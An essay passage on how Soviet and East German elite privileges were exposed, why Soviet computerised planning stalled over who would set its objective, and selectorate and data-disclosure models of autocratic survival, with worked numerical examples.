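Boris Yeltsin had enjoyed the cooks, the dacha and the food parcels, so he could describe them from experience. He also made a show of doing without them, by taking public transport and talking to people in the street. *Like Soviet Nomenklatura, Putin Elite Dangerously Isolating Itself from Russian People* (Goble, 2017) summarises the Moscow economist Yevgeny Gontmakher's argument that this did more to end the Soviet Union than the failed coup of August 1991. In Gontmakher's account, people living with constant shortages had grown angrier about the privileges but were afraid to protest openly until a career party man took up the cause. He thinks Yeltsin won support more by promising to get rid of the nomenklatura and its perks, which everyone could understand, than by talking abstractly about democracy.

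Gontmakher is probably right about the appeal. His larger claim is much less secure, because he was writing to warn Vladimir Putin's officials about their own habits and says little about the national movements or the failing economy. Yeltsin also had a stake in what he reported, since every revelation won him votes.

People sometimes acted on their anger without a politician to lead them. On a New Year's Eve near the end of the Soviet period, an official car crashed in the Ukrainian town of Chernigov, and people who ran to the scene found its boot full of meat and vodka. They took the food, smashed the car and towed what was left to the local party headquarters, according to the American magazine Time. Finding the goods in an official car gave them strong, direct evidence of privilege, but only in that one case.

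A systematic inquiry needed official powers, and the Soviet parliament set up a Commission on Privileges. Its best-known figure was Ella Pamfilova. Goble describes the commission as hers, but Time calls her a staff member, so she may not have been in charge. After nine months, the commission called for an end to officials' corrupt use of their positions.

Accounts conflict on when this happened. Goble dates the report to 6 July 1991 and says that Russia, under Yeltsin, declared its sovereignty six days later. But Russia declared sovereignty on 12 June 1990, so the report almost certainly dates from 6 June 1990, and the inquiry began around September 1989. Another article in Time, about the commission's work on dachas, mentions Nikolai Ryzhkov as premier, a post he left in January 1991, which also suggests 1990.

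According to Goble, the Soviet parliament rejected the commission's findings and left it to Russia's own parliament to move in the direction the commission wanted. Yet Time reported that a new Soviet law would transfer more than 20 of the elite's country houses to the Health Ministry and leave only Gorbachev and Ryzhkov with theirs. Deputies may have found it easier to give up some conspicuous houses than to accept a general judgment on how officials had used their posts.

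### The cameras at Wandlitz

East Germany's leaders lived in a guarded estate in the woods at Wandlitz, north of Berlin. The television service's first request to film there was refused. It got in on 24 November 1989, five weeks after the Politburo removed Erich Honecker, the country's leader since 1971. The resulting special edition of a youth programme survives as Deutsche Kinemathek's *Elf 99* (1989), which runs for under 22 minutes.

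Viewers saw a heated swimming pool with a solarium, Western washing machines and shelves of exotic fruit, in a country where most people could get none of these. The authorities had prepared the tour and admitted only registered journalists, so the crew may have seen only what their hosts were willing to show. By chance, the crew also met Kurt Hager, until recently the party's head of ideology, who was out walking with his wife, and the reporter Jan Carpentier asked him awkward questions. Hager replied that he had never been convinced he needed to live there, but "we had to bend to the orders of the party", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *East Germany's Leader Moves--but Cannot Hide His Elitist Past*.

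Egon Krenz, Honecker's successor, tried to pre-empt the story by inviting another television crew to his modest six-room house in an ordinary part of Berlin. During the programme he and his wife admitted that they had moved in only the day before, but did not mention that they had come from Wandlitz.

Parliament had meanwhile appointed a temporary committee on abuse of office, corruption and personal enrichment. Its chairman, Heinrich Toeplitz, gave an interim report on 1 December, the day parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution. The committee had found extensive building work for favoured people, some of it with manipulated financing. It could begin to trace who had paid for the leaders' comfortable lives, which television had already shown. Toeplitz listed country houses, hunting lodges and special hunting grounds for former leaders, and said that prosecutors were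 already at work.

Neues Deutschland, the ruling party's newspaper, reported all this the next day and called the session a tribunal. Krenz told the deputies that the whole old Politburo bore responsibility for serious political mistakes, but asked them to distinguish mistakes from crimes. The distinction was fair, but it was also convenient for Krenz, who had been a member of that Politburo.

Within days, crowds besieged the security police's buildings in Leipzig and Erfurt because they feared that officials were shredding evidence. In Leipzig, activists pushed their way in and leafed through the files while the police stood by, and the two sides then negotiated a joint check of the files. Some intellectuals, alarmed at the prospect of mob rule, proposed citizens' committees whose members would shadow every minister and senior bureaucrat at work, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Corruption stirs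 E. German fury*. The committees would have let citizens watch officials make decisions, which they could not do by reading archives.

### What opened files added

Historians could document the Soviet arrangements described in the previous section only after 1991, and the work was slow. Moscow and Tallinn settled on Heinrich Laura as minister in 1947, and Liivik published the sequence of dates 68 years later, in 2015. Krupyna's account of the Ukrainian cash envelopes appeared 67 years after the party abolished them. By the time these accounts were published, hardly anyone could still be held to account or refused a benefit.

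In Germany the files came sooner and in overwhelming numbers. A parliamentary inquiry collected 980,000 documents on Commercial Coordination, the secretive East German trading organisation that, among other things, supplied Wandlitz. Andrea Lederer, a member of the inquiry, objected to its conclusions in *Beschlußempfehlung und erster abweichender Bericht zum Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses* (1994). With one research assistant and a half-time secretary, she could not read everything, and she says openly that she chose her topics on political grounds. A government could hide an awkward fact by releasing more documents than investigators are able to read.

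Lederer belonged to the successor of East Germany's ruling party and was plainly defending some of its record, but she makes a good point about Wandlitz. She argues that its luxuries were modest by the standards of West German politicians and businessmen, and that the real offence was hypocrisy. The leaders broke the morality they preached by living on Western goods that they kept from their own people. Citizens who had accepted that morality had reason to be angry, even if the washing machines were ordinary.

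She also observes that the collapse of East Germany opened East German papers on trade between the two German states, while most West German papers on it remained closed. Historians of concealment therefore know most about governments that have fallen, and comparing the archives would make those governments look more secretive than surviving ones even if they were not.

### Policing by the party and the KGB

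The Communist parties had control commissions to catch officials who abused their posts. These commissions could call for files and punish members, so in principle they had far better access than any journalist. But they answered to the leaders whose arrangements they would have had to expose. The public heard nothing about the Kharkiv officials' complaint over the envelopes, which went to one of these commissions.

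The commissions were more active against people who had already lost favour. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Political Affairs* (1988) lists a translation of a December 1987 article in a Tajik party newspaper about the republic's control chief and the "cleansing" since the last congress. In East Germany the party summoned its Central Committee to hear the control commission's chairman on 3 December 1989, two days after Toeplitz had reported to parliament and more than six weeks after Honecker's fall.

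Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that *Pravda*, in an editorial on the Brezhnev years, had acknowledged that a lack of openness and of "effective control" delayed the exposure of abuses. The party was still addressing the problem in December 1990, when its Central Committee debated a report on privileges in the party's own organs and reminded party committees of their duty to fight breaches of party ethics.

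The KGB, the Soviet security police, found evidence easily when its chiefs wanted it. In 1982 it arrested Yuri Sokolov, the manager of Moscow's grandest food shop, and the state executed him two years later for bribery. More arrests followed among the city's trade officials. Yuri Andropov, the KGB's former head, became party leader soon after Sokolov's arrest, and Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, was a potential rival. Grishin kept his job under Andropov, but Gorbachev pensioned him off after 18 years in it, Frankland reported in *Purging of Russia's old guard continues*.

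The KGB may have been after Grishin all along, but that is an inference. Either way, prosecutors treated a shop manager's profiting from scarce food as a capital crime, while the official shops that reserved such food for senior functionaries stayed open. Even if all the charges were true, they could still have misled the public about who was taking the best food.

### Reading rank from obituaries

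Western analysts had almost no access, so they worked from what the Soviet authorities published. They noted the order of signatures under an obituary, who stood next to whom at a parade, and who dropped out of a list of dignitaries. The method, known as Kremlinology, relied on officials caring about protocol among themselves. A newspaper could not easily print names in a false order without confusing its own readers in the party. Funerals were especially useful because in 1982, 1984 and 1985 the man who chaired the dead leader's funeral commission became the next leader.

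Journalists made similar guesses, a few of which can be checked. The Press' *Polish strikers adamant* (1980) suggested on 28 August that Poland's leader, Edward Gierek, might be in danger; he lost his post early in September. Frankland wrote that Grishin would probably lose his Politburo seat next, and Grishin did. The Los Angeles Times thought that Krenz might become the chief victim of his own promise to tell the whole truth, and he was out within weeks. These guesses were right, but all three men were visibly in trouble. Conine made a harder guess. He thought it fair to assume that the 1986 letters in *Pravda* carried a message from Gorbachev, but then had to admit that the events that followed were puzzling, and fell back on the idea that the leadership was divided.

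Four newspaper forecasts are too few to show how well the professionals did, but they suggest that the method was good for telling who was rising or falling. The place of a signature under an obituary does not show who may use a closed clinic or who vetoed a minister. The CIA could learn more about such matters from a defector like Voslensky. The raw material was also not independent, as Curry found that censors in Poland checked obituaries too.

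### Did power have to shift first?

East Germany best supports the view that exposure works only when rulers are already losing power. The television crew got into Wandlitz after Honecker's fall, and the police in Leipzig let the activists in because they no longer dared to stop them. The Soviet commission fits this view fairly well, since a parliament with some genuinely elected members had appeared only in 1989.

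Exposure can cause a shift in power as well as result from one. Strzyżewski's leak did not depend on such a shift. Gierek was secure in 1977 and stayed in office for almost three more years, yet the censors' instructions became public within months. The leak required only a clerk with access and a way out of the country, and publishers whom the censors could not reach. In 1980, the strikers posted their demands while Gierek still held power, and they helped to bring him down. Gontmakher claims that exposure also helped to cause the shift in Yeltsin's case.

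The claim holds up better for the consequences of disclosure than for the disclosure of facts. Poland passed its censorship law only after Solidarity emerged. In the Soviet Union, the letters of 1986 changed nothing, and the dachas changed hands only in 1990. The Ukrainian envelopes are a partial exception. The party gave them up without losing any power, but the critics were its own members and the recipients kept most of their earnings.

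Early in 1990, Time reported, the Soviet Central Committee voted to give up some of its members' perks by recommending that the perks go to holders of government posts. Members of the nomenklatura held most of those posts, so in the short run the same people would keep their benefits under a different title. But officials who lost an election would now, in theory, lose the benefits too.

Many Soviet officials, including Yeltsin, went on to careers in the new Russian state. By 2017 Gontmakher was complaining about dachas built with misused public money, clinics reserved for the elite and official cars that forced other drivers off the road.

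## Soviet computer planning and the question of whose goal it served

In the 1960s, Soviet scientists proposed using computers to work out the national economic plan, while party officials still settled appointments and privileges in private. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that the party's new programme of 1961 gave computers a large part in building communism, and that the press began calling them "machines of communism". But a computer can find the best plan only after someone has defined the goal that the plan should serve.

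### How the goal decides the plan

The mathematics came from Leonid Kantorovich, who in 1939 worked out how a plywood trust should organise its production. His method, linear programming, finds the amounts of each product that make some total as large as possible without using more materials or labour than are available. By 1942 he had extended it to a whole economy, which he treated as a single factory, according to Ericson's *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (2018).

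Suppose a vehicle works makes buses and official cars. Each month it has 400 tonnes of steel and 36,000 hours of labour. A bus takes 4 tonnes and 200 hours, while a car takes 2 tonnes and 300 hours. If the works makes *b* buses and *c* cars, neither of which can be negative, its plan must satisfy two constraints:

- Steel: 4*b* + 2*c* ≤ 400
- Labour: 200*b* + 300*c* ≤ 36,000

These constraints describe what the factory can make, regardless of what anyone wants from it. The planner sets the goal through the objective function, which is the quantity to maximise. Here it is the number of buses times the points for each bus, plus the number of cars times the points for each car.

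The possible plans fill a four-sided area on a graph, and one of its corners always gives the highest score, though another plan may tie with it. The corners are making nothing, 100 buses and no cars, 120 cars and no buses, and 60 buses and 80 cars.

| Points per bus | Points per car | Score for 100 buses | Score for 60 buses and 80 cars | Score for 120 cars | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
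| 3 | 1 | 300 | 260 | 120 | 100 buses |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 140 | 120 | 60 buses and 80 cars |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 220 | 240 | 120 cars |

Every row uses the same steel, labour and arithmetic. The director could truthfully tell people waiting for a bus that a computer had found the optimal plan, even if that plan was to build 120 official cars and no buses.

The calculation also values each input by how much the best score would rise with a little more of it. If a bus and a car each earn one point, another tonne of steel adds 0.125 points and another 100 hours of labour add 0.25. If a bus earns three points, the steel adds 0.75 points a tonne and the extra labour adds nothing, because the factory already has more labour than it can use. Soviet economists called these figures "objectively determined valuations". The name was fair in that anyone using the same constraints and points would get the same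 figures, but they still depended on the points chosen.

A planner can also put the goal into the constraints. If cars earn no points but the factory has a standing order for at least 80 of them, the best plan is again 60 buses and 80 cars. An inspector who read only the objective function would wrongly conclude that the factory's only goal was to make buses.

### The network that nobody built

On 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo to fund the All-State Automated System (OGAS, from its Russian initials), which would connect the planned economy by computer. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the state would still make economic decisions by plan rather than by market prices, but computer models would speed them up, and Glushkov even considered electronic money. The institute that developed Kantorovich's ideas intended its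 models to be the system's software.

The New East Digital Archive reports that the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised Glushkov their support. The finance minister refused, according to the notes to a podcast, The History of Computing (2020). A party congress still ordered the development of OGAS the following year, but the national network was never built.

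Gerovitch thinks computerised decisions threatened the established hierarchy of power. Officials at every level resisted, and government agencies put the reform through reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped. According to a passage quoted in the American magazine Reason, the ministries did not want to share information or authority, so each built a system incompatible with the others.

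Benjamin Peters, who wrote *How Not to Network a Nation*, also blames the institutions, but he doubts that they formed much of a hierarchy. He thinks the Soviet administration had "too much, not too little flexibility", with managers pushing in different directions, in a passage quoted in Danny Reviews' review of the book. If he is right, OGAS was blocked by rival offices each protecting its own territory, rather than by a united elite protecting a shared secret.

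A simpler explanation is that the country had too few computers. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 and the United States had 62,500, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). The Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which was supposed to design the computerised economy, got its first machine in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. When its economists asked the defence ministry to share the network it was building, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, that the economists got none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

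Shortage explains much of the national network's failure, but not how officials used the computers they had. Ericson counts almost 4,000 automated management systems installed between 1966 and 1978. Gosplan, the state planning committee, used computers to process information where it could. It considered optimisation results in preliminary discussions, but they did not influence its actual decisions. Officials were evidently much less willing to let computers choose between plans than to let them do calculations.

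### Who would write the objective?

The staff of the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute, founded in 1963, disagreed about what a socialist economy should maximise. Ericson distinguishes three approaches. Kantorovich and others took the targets from the political leadership and looked for the plan that met them at the lowest cost or with the most output. The economist Vasily Nemchinov wanted to build the objective from "rational, scientifically based norms". Viktor Volkonskii wanted to base it on what users demanded, with feedback similar to a market's.

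Each approach would have let different people set the goal. The first left that power with the party leaders. The second would have given it to the experts who decided how much meat or housing was rational, much as the staff of the housing office decide what counts as need. Volkonskii's approach would have given ordinary buyers some influence, though somebody would still have had to decide how much weight to give a ministry's demand relative to a family's.

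Aron Katsenelinboigen, who helped develop these methods for about fifteen years, also criticised a popular model by Viktor Novozhilov. The model took the quantities of final goods as given and calculated how to make them with the least labour. Katsenelinboigen (1986) explains in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that this made the prices look properly Marxist but left out the question of how much of each good to make. Such a model could calculate how to build 80 official cars with the least labour without anyone having to justify the number.

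He and several colleagues instead proposed that the system as a whole should maximise people's satisfaction. Each level of the hierarchy would set prices for the level below, and the units there would maximise profit at those prices. A factory manager could then serve the national objective without knowing what it was. The scheme was elegant, but it would have worked just as well for a concealed objective. A manager who saw that steel was expensive would not know whether it was being used to build hospitals or country houses for officials.

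It was also doubtful whether even the leaders shared a single objective that could be written down. Suppose one leader ranks weapons above housing and housing above tractors. A second ranks housing first, then tractors, then weapons, and a third ranks tractors first, then weapons, then housing. Two of the three prefer weapons to housing, two prefer housing to tractors, and two prefer tractors to weapons. These majority preferences form a circle, so voting gives the programmer no ranking to use.

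The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid such trouble while meeting a few reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, applies the theorem to the ten-man Politburo of 1930 and suggests that the group's need for someone to break deadlocks helped make Stalin a dictator. The archives show colleagues referring unresolved questions to Stalin, though the theorem does not show that the ten men's preferences were cyclical. Arrow sat on a panel that assessed Soviet computing for President Kennedy. He was unimpressed, and thought that computers in such a role might be merely "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

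The planners had practical objections too. Gosplan dismissed the optimal plans as forecasts at best, because a Soviet plan was supposed to be an order. The models also needed accurate figures for what every product required. By Ericson's count there were over 400 million of these norms, and many were unrealistically optimistic to put pressure on producers. The economists had assumed that factories would report their capacity honestly, but a factory that did so could expect a harder target. A group under Aleksandr Lerner tried to design incentives for telling the truth, but Lerner lost his job after he said he wanted to emigrate to Israel, and the work went little further.

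Reformers attacked the project from the other side, calling it a technocratic utopia and an attempt to build "a golden cage". They argued that the economy needed markets and less party interference. Katsenelinboigen largely agreed about the reforms but thought a reformed economy would also need the mathematics. By then Gosplan was losing what interest it had. In the early 1970s it reduced its department for mathematical methods to a subdepartment, and the number of articles under that heading in the journal *Planovoe Khoziaistvo* fell from ten in 1972 to two in 1979, after which the heading disappeared.

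### Working backwards from the results

Western economists had the opposite problem to Kantorovich's, because they could see some of what the Soviet economy produced and wanted to know what goal it served. In a 1961 study, Abram Bergson of Harvard introduced the term "planners' preferences" for the aims of the party leadership, which played the role that consumers' wishes play in a market economy. The Polish economist Jan Drewnowski proposed a similar idea at about the same time. Ericson's *Planners' Preferences* defines the term as the objective function that economists use to make sense of a planned economy's decisions.

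At the vehicle works, someone who knows the constraints and sees a plan for 120 cars and no buses can conclude that the planner values a bus at no more than two-thirds of a car. A mixed plan of 60 buses and 80 cars reveals less about the planner's values, because it is the best plan whenever a bus is worth between two-thirds of a car and two cars. Planners with quite different priorities could therefore choose the same plan.

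The method could be informative about broad priorities. By Bergson's figures, defence took 1% of national output in 1928, 6.2% in 1937 and 13.8% in 1940. Consumers' purchases did not drive that increase, and it is hard to believe that it happened without the leadership wanting it.

But the inference depends on knowing what else the regime could have done. If the bus engines never arrive, a planner who values one bus as highly as three cars will still make 120 cars and no buses. An outsider who does not know about the missing engines will wrongly infer that the planner put officials' comfort first.

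Mistaken or secret figures also cause trouble. *Tea Leaves and Productivity* (Rosefielde, 2003) compares two estimates of the defence burden for 1955, Bergson's 10.2% and the CIA's 19.5%. Bergson used the official defence budget and 1937 prices, while the CIA used 1982 prices. Factories also falsified their results. *Forging Success* (2009) quotes a Soviet statistical official who, in a 1989 interview, called the padding of output reports "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring.

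Even accurate figures may reflect the preferences of someone other than the person credited with them. When Gregory compared Bergson's idea with the archives of the 1930s, he found that the leadership consistently set only two main figures, grain collections and the investment budget in roubles. The ministries fought over their shares of investment and were then largely free to spend the money as they chose, and nobody seemed to know how much real construction it bought. Producers made most of the decisions about who got what. An economist who attributed all these decisions to Stalin would have mistaken the preferences of hundreds of ministry officials and factory directors for his.

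The method can also become circular. If economists assume that a regime wanted whatever it produced, no outcome can count as a mistake. Ericson warns that planners' preferences sometimes served merely to rationalise decisions after the fact. According to Rosefielde, Bergson himself later doubted the concept.

Evidence of a particular choice is more useful. In 1931–32, Stalin treated claims of hunger in other regions as a counter-revolutionary offence, but he angrily ordered his trade minister to send grain to western Georgia and see to its delivery personally. Georgia was his birthplace and his most solid base of power. His letters show that he knew of the shortage and made an exception, which no table of national grain output could have revealed. Even so, Gregory's overall impression is that Stalin tried to limit such political gifts. National figures would also have missed benefits as small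 as the Ukrainian cash envelopes, but statistical tests on individual decisions might have detected them.

### Why officials avoided fixed rules

Long before OGAS, Soviet leaders avoided binding themselves to general rules, which Gregory considers a major surprise of the archives. Ministries had no charters, each round of planning began with new guidelines, and a superior could override any plan. The Politburo considered about 3,000 questions a year. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, personally had to decide which regional party boss would get an imported car. In 1933 Stalin complained that the paperwork was piling up to his chest and told his colleagues to decide for themselves, but within weeks he was berating them for distributing tractors against his instructions.

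A formula for allocating cars and tractors would have saved these men a great deal of work. Gregory argues that they were reluctant to use one because officials at every level gained power by granting favours, and a rule that allocated the goods would have taken that power away. An objective function would have been such a rule. A minister who wanted extra cars for an ally would have had to change the points, add a constraint or override the result, any of which could have left a record.

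The top leaders seem to have been less worried. Katsenelinboigen argues that most of them liked mathematical planning because it promised a better economy while leaving the political system alone, including the party's control of appointments. Market reforms would have threatened that control, since workers responsible for their own results would need the right to choose their managers. He was an insider judging other people's motives, but his account fits the promises Brezhnev and Kosygin made to Glushkov.

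This does not prove that the officials who resisted feared exposure. Officials would have sent the proposal back for another review whether they wanted to keep control of the cars or keep the allocation out of writing, and the histories of OGAS mostly describe the first motive. Still, the resistance is evidence that automation does not always help a hidden elite. Officials who traded favours already had an arrangement that left few records. Optimal planning would have required them to put numbers on their priorities, in files that programmers and rival ministries might read, even if the public never saw them.

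## The selectorate model of small ruling coalitions

A leader who hands out cars and meat as favours has to decide how many people to reward and how much to give each one. Selectorate theory derives both choices from a mathematical model of how leaders stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, uses the theory to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others stay in power through years of corruption and war. The theory also explains why a ruler would want to reward a tiny group inside a political system that formally includes everybody, though it doesn't assume that anyone hides anything.

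### Selectors and supporters

The theory sorts a country's residents by their part in choosing its leader. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with a formal say in the choice; other residents have none. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of selectors whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a two-party parliamentary system, a prime minister needs about half the seats and about half the votes in each of them, so W is roughly a quarter of the voters. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition might be a few dozen generals and party bosses.

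The leader controls revenue, R, and can spend it on public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which go only to members of the coalition. She keeps whatever she does not spend. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the full model. Its examples of private goods include bribes, state-granted monopolies and access to shops that take only foreign currency. Soviet food parcels would also qualify.

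Many policies combine the two kinds of good. The 2002 article cites the political scientist Robert Bates on African governments that bought every farmer's crop at one fixed price, usually below the world price. To keep production up, they provided cheap loans, seed, fertiliser and irrigation. Officials decided who got these subsidies, but a farmer who knew only the fixed price would have thought the system even-handed. Similarly, a leader with few supporters can set a high general tax rate and exempt them from it.

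The number of supporters a leader needs determines whether it is cheaper to please them with private payments or public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader who can either divide $1,000 among her supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to every resident. If she needs 10 supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the money, but if she needs 100, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are equally attractive.

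### A simplified version with numbers

The published model allows for many different tastes. A single formula is easier to calculate with, although the one below is a simplification and its numbers are invented. Suppose the leader spends all of R. She puts an amount *x* into public goods and divides the rest equally among the W members of her coalition. Each member's satisfaction is then

10 · ln(*x*) + (R − *x*)/W

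The first term is the value of the public goods. It contains a natural logarithm (ln), so each extra unit of public spending adds less than the one before. The second term is the member's private share. One more unit of public spending adds 10/*x* to the first term and subtracts 1/W from the second. Members are best off when the gain equals the loss, at *x* = 10W, unless 10W exceeds the budget. The results for R = 1,000,000 are as follows.

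| Coalition size W | Public goods | Private share per member | Satisfaction of a member | Satisfaction of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 138 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 90 | 205 | 115 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 10,059 | 69 |

Public spending falls by 99.9% between the first row and the last because the leader has fewer people to please, not because the country is poorer or the leader greedier. The size of the drop depends on the formula. If public goods mattered a hundred times as much to people (1,000 instead of 10), a leader with 100 supporters would spend 100,000 on them.

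### Why supporters stay loyal

A rival could offer the same 100 people the same million, so it is not obvious why the leader can keep any of it. In each round of the full model, the leader names her coalition and makes an offer, a challenger does the same, and every selector backs one of them. The challenger wins only if fewer than W members of the leader's coalition stay with her and at least W members of his own choose him.

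The challenger is weak because nobody can hold him to promises about later rounds. In the model, selectors have an "affinity" for each politician, which might be friendship or a shared ideology. Everybody knows the affinities for the sitting leader, who has already filled her coalition with the people who like her best. The affinities for the challenger become known only after he takes office, and he then picks his own favourites, who may not include the people who put him there. If he needs 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000,000, someone who defects to him has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place.

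That chance is W/S. Supporters' resulting attachment to the leader is called the loyalty norm. W/S is the usual measure of it, and a lower ratio means stronger loyalty.

Because supporters fear exclusion, the leader can pay them much less than the challenger offers. Let *G* be the private share he can offer for one round by spending everything, and *g* the share she pays in every round. Let δ be the value today of one unit of private goods in the next round. In the simplified version, a member compares two prospects:

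- Staying loyal brings *g* in every round, which is worth *g*/(1 − δ) today.
- Defecting brings *G* once, then a W/S chance of *g* in each later round.

Public goods drop out of the comparison because both politicians would provide the same amount. The member is indifferent when

*g* = *G*(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the coalition again has 100 members. The challenger can offer each member 9,990. The leader needs to pay each of them only about 999 a round, because 999 in every round is worth as much as a single payment of 9,990. After also paying for the public goods, she keeps about 899,000 of the million.

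Now suppose that only 200 people have a say in choosing the leader, as in a small royal court. A defector has a one in two chance of a place in the next coalition, so the leader has to pay each member about 1,816 and keeps about 817,000. Giving a vote to a million people whose votes hardly matter therefore earns her about 82,000 more a round. It costs each of her supporters about 800, so they have reason to dislike the universal vote even when it is a sham. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders would most like "autocratic regimes with universal suffrage", which they take to imply rigged elections.

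Patient insiders are also paid less. If they valued the next round's payment only half as much as today's, the leader would have to pay each of them about 4,995. Insiders also don't always want a smaller coalition. Having fewer members gives each a larger share, but it also strengthens the loyalty norm, so the leader spends less on them in total. In the full model, members of a very small coalition would like it to shrink further, provided they keep their own places, while members of a fairly large one would like it to grow.

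These results hold where W is no more than about half of S. If a system requires a larger majority, the effects of W and S on spending reverse. The leader never loses in the model, so the authors have to explain separately why real leaders fall. They suggest that money she has kept back can buy support in a crisis. They also point out that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average. They add that the first years are the most dangerous because supporters do not yet know whom a new ruler will keep.

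### The Soviet Union as a small coalition

The Soviet Union seems to fit the theory well. Almost every adult could vote, usually for a single party-approved candidate, while a few people at the top decided who ruled. Whereas the tsars had chosen most of their senior officials from the aristocracy, the party could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Officials therefore knew that others could take their places and privileges.

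Who belongs to the selectorate is less clear. It could be all the voters or, as the 2002 article suggests for single-party states, the members of the party. The choice hardly matters when the coalition is tiny. In the example above, the leader would pay each supporter 1,008 a round if S were 10,000, compared with 999 when S is 1,000,000.

The size of the coalition is a more serious difficulty. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev, but the Central Committee kept him in office. Seven years later both bodies turned against him. So W might have been a majority of the Presidium's dozen or so members or of the Central Committee's more than one hundred, and it may have changed from one crisis to the next. It was certainly much smaller than the nomenklatura, since a leader could stay in power without the support of most of the people in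 the 41,000 posts on the central list.

The 1 in 10,000 chance also exaggerates the danger of a change of leader. Andrei Gromyko became foreign minister under Khrushchev and kept the post under the next three party leaders. Whatever he thinks of them, a successor needs people who can run a ministry or an army, and some of them have power of their own. The Soviet state also provided free schooling and health care to the whole population. This is more than one would expect from such a small coalition, though the theory does not rule it out, because even the leader with 100 supporters provides some public goods.

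### Who knows who belongs

The model explains why a leader might favour a few people, but not why she would hide it. In the model, everybody knows which selectors like her best, and therefore who belongs to her coalition. The challenger uses this knowledge to aim his offer at the member who is easiest to win over.

A secret coalition would make the leader harder to overthrow. A challenger might spend his money on people whose support she does not need, and members who wanted to plot against her would not know whom to approach. But secrecy could weaken members' loyalty, because they could not check whether she was treating the others better or had enough support to stay in power. The published model does not settle which effect would be stronger.

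W also includes only people who help to keep the leader in office. Many of the 500 favoured applicants in the imaginary housing office may have had no influence over who ran the city, in which case a small W would not explain why they got flats. Such petty favouritism could exist even in a democracy whose leader needs millions of votes. Likewise, if AI takes over officials' work, W falls only if the leader no longer needs those officials' support.

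*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) examines why leaders hide serious illness from their own supporters. A dying leader cannot promise private goods for long, so supporters who learn of her condition start looking for another patron. The article gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years. He kept the loyalty of the army and the elite while the economy collapsed, but lost it when his health declined and they feared that his wife would succeed him. Insiders usually know more than the public about a leader's health, but a leader has good reason to keep even them uncertain.

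### Why autocrats publish or withhold data

The public's ignorance can protect a ruler. People who are angry about the economy may stay at home because they do not know whether others are angry too, and a small protest is easy to put down. When official figures are public, citizens learn about the economy and also know that others have seen the same figures. Many autocrats still publish a good deal, even though withholding the figures would seem to be safer for them.

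Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) propose in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* that some leaders publish economic data to frighten their own elites. A coup shows the public that the regime is divided, and well-informed citizens are more likely to use that opportunity to overthrow the whole regime. Publishing more data therefore endangers both the leader and his rivals, but it makes a coup especially risky for the rivals.

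Suppose the leader takes 60% of the regime's income and the rest of the elite takes 40%. If the elite removes him, it gets 60% instead of 40%, but the risk of a popular uprising that removes them all from power doubles. With no published data and no risk of an uprising, the elite gains by removing him. If he publishes enough data to raise the risk to 25%, loyalty gives the elite a 75% chance of 40, which is worth 30. A coup gives it a 50% chance of 60, also worth 30, and in the model the elite then leaves him in place. The leader is better off with a 25% risk of an uprising than with certain removal.

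If a coup would triple the risk instead, because the regime depends more heavily on this particular leader, he needs to raise it to only about 14%. An entrenched ruler can therefore afford to publish less. (These numbers are invented too, and they leave out an extra benefit that the published model gives both sides when they stay together.)

To test the argument, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland scored governments on whether 240 of their statistics appeared in the World Bank's database between 1980 and 2010. They treated ordinary gaps in the data as a sign of secrecy, with some allowance for poor states that may be unable to collect the figures. Among autocracies, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 35–40% lower risk of a coup. In one type of regime, a new leader's risk of being ousted by a coup in his first year was about 3.25% near the bottom of the scale and 1.75% near the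 top. As they had expected, new leaders published slightly more, and dictators whose regimes centred on them published less.

The evidence comes from only 36 or 37 coups, depending on how the researchers classified regimes. When they allowed the effect to vary with economic growth, their estimates barely changed, but the range of uncertainty included zero in five of six versions. They also say that such data cannot establish cause. Competent governments might both produce better statistics and suffer fewer coups.

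Their earlier work supports the other half of the argument. A one-standard-deviation rise in the same score was associated with a 38–61% higher risk that an autocracy would give way to democracy. But openness does not reliably bring democracy. The same three researchers report in their 2018 book, *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, that a new despotic regime most often replaces the old one.

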